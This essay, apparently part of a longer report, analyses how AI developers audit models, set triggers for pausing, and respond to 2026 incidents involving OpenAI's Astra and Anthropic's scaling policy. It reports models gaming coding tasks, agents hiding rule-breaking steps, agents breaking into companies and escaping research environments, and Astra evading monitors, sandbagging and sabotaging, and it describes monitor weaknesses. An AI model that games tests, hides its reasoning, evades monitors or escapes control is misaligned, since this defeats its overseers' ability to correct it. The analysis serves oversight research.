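In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic accepts that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to be confident of getting it right on the first attempt, so it proposes to catch and correct mistakes. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If any method gave a warning, they would find the approximate cause, return to as early a point in training as necessary, change the training and try again. They would also monitor the model after release as a second line of defence. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model gaming coding tasks, and changes to its training partly corrected this.

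The argument holds only if the loop ends after a reasonably small number of attempts and a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic expects about half a dozen methods, none of them reliable alone, to together catch any dangerous fault in an early AGI system. If each of six methods misses half of all faults and they fail independently, a fault gets past all six 1.6% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the model recognises audits and evades all six together, the figure rises to about 11%. The number of methods therefore matters less than whether they could fail for the same reason, and several would weaken together if models learned to notice when people are examining them.

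Repeatedly retraining a model until one passes the audits can make a pass less reassuring. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its training produces a faulty model 10% or 95% of the time, thinks both equally likely, and has audits that miss 1% of faulty models and never raise a false alarm. If the first model passes, the chance that it has a hidden fault is about 1%. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the training almost certainly has the 95% fault rate, and the chance of a hidden fault is 16%, even though the audits are just as accurate. Anthropic raises this objection itself and suggests that thousands of attempts might be safe with excellent and varied methods, but that a handful might be too many with only two or three methods.

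The essay also relies on the observation that there had been essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The break-ins of 2026 complicate this claim because Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the risk, although a better test might have revealed it. A defender of bumpers could reply that the loop worked, since monitoring and searches of old records found the fault and the developer changed its tests. But by then the faults had already affected real organisations, and in OpenAI's case a repair and restart came four days before the attack.

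Some warnings will also be ambiguous, because a behavioural test can't clearly distinguish a mistake from an intention. Anthropic would act when well-informed experts judge that a model is less aligned than expected or has a real chance of being severely misaligned. It adds that these judgements will have to take competitors into account, which gives a company in a race a reason to choose the less alarming interpretation.

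Anthropic limits the argument to systems at about the level of human experts. It expects both assumptions to start failing once systems reason much better than people, and hopes that AI systems will be doing much of the safety work by then. The study of automated repair gives this hope some support, but its agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by concealing a step that broke the rules. The researchers could detect this because they had fixed the rules and the tests in advance. For a fault that nobody has described yet, people would have to judge the AI's diagnosis directly, as METR had to do with its AI analysts in August.

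## Deciding when a signal calls for action

Once investigators have explained a fault, someone still has to decide whether it justifies stopping a training run or holding back a product. Waiting for certainty usually means acting too late, but a developer that stopped for every odd result would make little progress. It helps to decide beforehand how probable a danger must be to warrant action.

### The trigger rule

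Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. Then

act when p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / L

Suppose pausing a project costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $200 million if the danger is real. The loss is 20 times the cost, so the trigger is a 5% probability of danger. At a probability of 8%, waiting costs $16 million on average and pausing costs $10 million, so the developer should pause even though the danger is probably absent.

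L is only the loss that the action would prevent. If the pause had an even chance of working, it would avert $100 million on average and the trigger would rise to 10%. Cheaper responses should have lower triggers. If closer monitoring costs $1 million and averts half of the $200 million loss, it is worth doing once the probability reaches 1%. Adding a pause, which costs another $10 million and averts the other half, is worth doing only once the probability reaches 10%.

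An indicator helps with a decision only if it can move the probability across the trigger for action. In the earlier example, one system in ten had a fault. Both indicators fired for 60% of the faulty systems, but the better one fired for 5% of the sound systems and the worse one for 30%. If acting on a system counts as a loss of 1 and each fault that nobody acts on counts as a loss of 20, the total losses for 1,000 systems are as follows.

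| Policy | Cost of acting | Loss from missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Act on every system | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Act when the better indicator fires | 105 | 800 | 905 |
| Act when the worse indicator fires | 330 | 800 | 1,130 |

When the better indicator does not fire, the probability of a fault is 4.5%, just below the trigger for action, so the developer should leave those systems alone. When the worse indicator does not fire, the probability is still 6%, which is above the trigger. The developer should therefore act whether or not that indicator fires, and relying on it is worse than ignoring it.

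The rule doesn't help anyone who treats the loss as infinite, as people sometimes do with human extinction, because any probability above zero would then exceed the trigger. Acting can also carry grave risks, for instance if a pause lets a less careful rival build the system first. Those risks belong on the cost side, and they need as much scrutiny as the danger that the action is meant to prevent.

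A company and the public can apply the rule to the same evidence and get different triggers. The company bears the whole cost of a pause but would bear only part of the loss from a disaster. If it counts only a tenth of the loss in the example, its trigger rises from 5% to 50%. If it also thinks there is an even chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, the expected benefit of pausing halves and the trigger reaches 100%, so no evidence would make pausing worthwhile. Liability for damage can make the company count more of the loss, and common rules for all developers can reduce the chance that a rival causes the harm anyway.

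### Repeated checks

Monitoring teams check the same systems repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. If an indicator gives a false alarm in 5% of checks of a sound system, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% with monthly checks (1 − 0.95¹²) and 93% with weekly checks.

A team can reduce this by acting only when a second, independent indicator also fires. If the second indicator has the same 5% false alarm rate, both fire falsely in 0.25% of checks, and the chance of a false alarm over the year falls to 3%. But the team also misses more faults, because two indicators that each catch 60% of faults will both catch only 36%. If a fault persists and each monthly check has an independent chance of detecting it, the average wait rises from 1.7 months to 2.8. That extra month would use up nearly a third of the 3.5 months of usable notice in the example of agents that conceal their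 mistakes. The real delay could be longer, since a fault that escapes one check will often escape the next for the same reason.

If the two indicators share a cause, so that the second gives a false alarm half the times the first does, the chance of a false alarm in a year is 26%.

Whether to wait for confirmation depends on the base rate of faults. Suppose a team acts when the probability of a fault reaches 5%. If one system in a hundred has a fault, a single alarm from the better indicator raises the probability to 11%, and the team should act at once, although 89% of such alarms are false. If one system in a thousand has a fault, the same alarm raises the probability only to 1.2%, and the team should wait for the second indicator, whose alarm would raise it to 13%. Teams that follow this rule will often be wrong in public, so it would help to announce beforehand how many false alarms to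 expect.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the "Critical" finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets triggers based on what models can do. When a model reaches the High level in a dangerous field, OpenAI does not release the model until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical in cyberattack skill if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

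These triggers can fire before any harm has occurred, but OpenAI has some discretion over how to respond. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. It also matters who does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

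OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then in development. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, work on a Critical model would have continued for 25 days under controls the company already considered too weak.

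The finding delayed Astra, but OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model on 3 September, with the most advanced cyberattack skills available only to a small group of testers. One piece of evidence was a test, modelled on the July attack, in which the agent could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs and Astra in none. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

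Another warning sign, reduced visibility into what a model is doing, did not by itself require anyone to stop, because the High and Critical thresholds measure ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. That argument is reasonable, but good results are less reassuring when a model has become better at hiding bad ones.

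By the end of November, OpenAI was arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Developers can easily compute perplexity on an agreed text, but they would also need the other evaluations that OpenAI proposes, because later training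 can make a model a much better agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

### A trigger for individual runs

OpenAI's most mechanical trigger, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), applies to a single training run or test. When monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which fits the trigger rule because stopping one run for a few hours does little harm and an escape may do much more.

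OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a 30-minute rule does not help when an action raises no alert. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

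### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally contained a much stronger trigger. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and it committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, released on 24 February. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

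The trigger rule helps explain Anthropic's reasoning. If rivals carry on, a company that pauses loses more and prevents less harm, so it needs a higher probability of danger to justify pausing. But the pledge was valuable because it took the decision away from people who would be under commercial pressure when the time came. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth much. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May. Even if every revision was an improvement, outsiders can infer little about what a company will do from a threshold it can rewrite in a month.

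The change matters beyond one company because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, frameworks of this kind became a foundation for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Such a law enforces whatever trigger a company's current framework contains, even a weak one.

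### What the signals of 2026 led to

| Signal | Trigger fixed in advance? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | No | Stopped the riskiest agent work in its research clusters; paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks; held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Astra may be Critical, 7 August | Yes | Paused Astra work that missed the stricter controls |
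| Astra is Critical, 1 September | Yes | Released it on 3 September with restricted access |
| Astra is harder to monitor, 3 September | No | Released it and continued to investigate |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, 20 September | No | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| No specific incident, November | No | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks |

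During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration. The company fixed what they found, restricted network access further and resumed training. It reported that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and invisible to its monitors, so there may still have been routes that were difficult to exploit or partly visible.

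The pause uncovered real faults in systems that OpenAI had already spent two months hardening. That supports pausing, but it also raises the question of how OpenAI knew that 11 days were enough. A good trigger specifies when the response should end as well as when it should start, and someone other than the developer checks that the condition for ending it has been met. OpenAI set and judged its own condition for ending the pause. It has since introduced a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work, as OpenAI reported in November.

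Anthropic's delay is harder to assess because no signal prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei saying that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". If the agents' time horizon doubles every four months, the six-week delay covers about a third of a doubling. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he will extend it if he is not satisfied in January.

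Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. It adds that the company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that Anthropic kept releasing new products on schedule. The blogger still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic could in principle confirm the dates, which would answer much of the objection.

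Anthropic also set itself a rule that needs no probability estimate. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security work is allowed. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The detection delays in the earlier table of incidents suggest that the longer period is more useful. People noticed two of the six incidents within 14 days and four within 90.

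### The pandemic comparison

Every trigger depends on people who are willing to act when it fires. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used the covid-19 pandemic to examine whether institutions would act during a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff is supposed to let people learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic offered the same three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

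When COVID-19 emerged, countries had experience of SARS, a related disease, but did not adapt the lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month of warning while the epidemic grew in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020, commentators still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. A timely response meant acting before there was a consensus and risking looking hysterical, while those who played down the danger looked prudent. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow AI takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

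Rohin Shah, who had argued in 2018 that engineers would fix faults as they appeared, gave several reasons to expect a better response to AI problems than to covid. Most institutions took about two months to respond to covid, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a problem that develops over years. The pandemic also brought unfamiliar problems, such as a shortage of masks in every country at once, whereas he expects the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as systems grow stronger. Developers can also prevent a dangerous system from being built, while nobody can rule out new viruses. He accepted the objection that governments had failed at problems they already understood, such as scaling up tests and reusing scarce equipment. He also noted that a slow takeoff might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments act in March 2020.

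Another commenter thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly, but expected people to see AI doing a lot of economically important work long before it becomes dangerous. Others replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given ample warning of a pandemic. Krakovna doubted that seeing capable AI at work would lead people to agree about its dangers. If every home had a robot, she suggested, some people would take the dangers of general AI more seriously, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

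Shah's argument from time looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Two months for an emergency order is still short compared with the ten months or more that agents would need to progress from 16-hour tasks to tasks of a working month, but a law takes longer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. In those 18 months, the agents' time horizon would double four or five times, at a rate of once every four months.

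Krakovna later thought, however, that governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, and inferred that disasters with weaker AI systems might teach institutions to react better. The incidents at OpenAI fit that pattern, since the company noticed the September escape far sooner than it had noticed its part in the July attack.

### Whether a warning shot would be enough

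A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a wider danger. Nate Soares, the MIRI researcher who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that a warning shot would probably not change much, though some people who accept that governments ignore gradual signs still expect them to respond to one. His main evidence was research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Covid killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, yet governments did not ban such research afterwards. This research involves few laboratories and little money, so it should be far easier to stop than AI development, in which companies and countries have invested enormous sums.

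The example is strong but not conclusive. Nobody has established that covid came from a laboratory, so it was an ambiguous warning about laboratory research. By contrast, an AI agent that breaks into a company leaves records that can identify whose agent it was. Governments can also respond late, as when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. That supports Soares's pessimism about speed more than the claim that no response will come, but when the lead time is short, a late response has the same effect as none.

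A warning can also push people in the wrong direction. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Americans already knew about Soviet advances in bombs and missiles, but the satellite made them feel how much those advances mattered. The launch led to a race. Congress passed a major education law within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. An alarming AI incident, especially one involving a Chinese system, could likewise persuade Americans to develop AI faster.

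### Preparing without exaggerating

The best way to handle this uncertainty is to decide on responses before an incident occurs. People can agree on a response more easily when they do not yet know which company or country the incident will embarrass. They can also write down what would not count as a reason to act, which makes it harder to dismiss or exaggerate a warning afterwards.

In October, Stephen Casper and others at Harvard's Belfer Center published one such exercise, a "pre-mortem" of a terrorist attack that uses AI and is large enough to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper says the exercise aims to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion so that such an attack does not happen again.

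He expects the threat to come mostly from open models and poorly protected closed ones. Open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so he thought an open model might match the cyberattack skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. If that lag holds, a finding like OpenAI's in September also gives about six months' warning that open models will reach the same capability. Defenders could use that time to repair critical systems, and a government could commit in advance to start that work whenever a closed model crosses such a threshold.

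People preparing for a catastrophe may be tempted to overstate weak evidence, since they may want a warning shot to happen. Exaggeration makes their alarms less informative. Suppose the prior probability of a danger is 5%, and a group raises the alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. Its alarm raises the probability to 32%. If the group starts to raise the alarm in half of the harmless cases, the same alarm raises the probability only to 9%, and a policymaker who acts at 10% will rightly do nothing.

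Loose wording can also give readers a reason to doubt a warning. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which could mean anything from a break-in to a trivial request to a website. The Harvard Gazette's introduction to the interview states that agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. The larger figure may be right, but readers cannot tell how many of those cases were serious, and anyone who finds a trivial one will have a reason to doubt the rest.

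### Whether people heeded the warnings of 2026

Developers responded faster than the pandemic comparison would suggest. OpenAI paused some work immediately after discovering its part in the July attack. Anthropic searched its own records within days, and the heads of both companies now want the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a paced frontier. The paced frontier would block the training or release of models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Anthropic had a similar commitment of its own until February, but the law would bind every developer.

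The pauses were short, though, and the companies chose when they ended. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, so it may be less willing to pause alone again. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Investors did not seem deterred by Anthropic's prospectus, which warned of a possible "existential threat to humanity". Its share offering in November raised $81 billion, the most on record. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

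Governments did less. The White House accord has no legal force. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could speed up detection when an agent crosses a border. But the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on the day of the accord never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had ruled out slowing it down. No federal law requires developers to stop at any threshold, and state laws mostly require them to report harm and follow their own policies.

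The response also depended on the kind of warning. Developers tightened isolation and monitoring within weeks after agents broke into real companies, an event that left victims and logs and made headlines. Astra's reasoning becoming harder to read had no victim, and the release went ahead on the day OpenAI disclosed the problem. This second warning is more relevant to concealed misalignment, the danger least likely to be revealed by a break-in.
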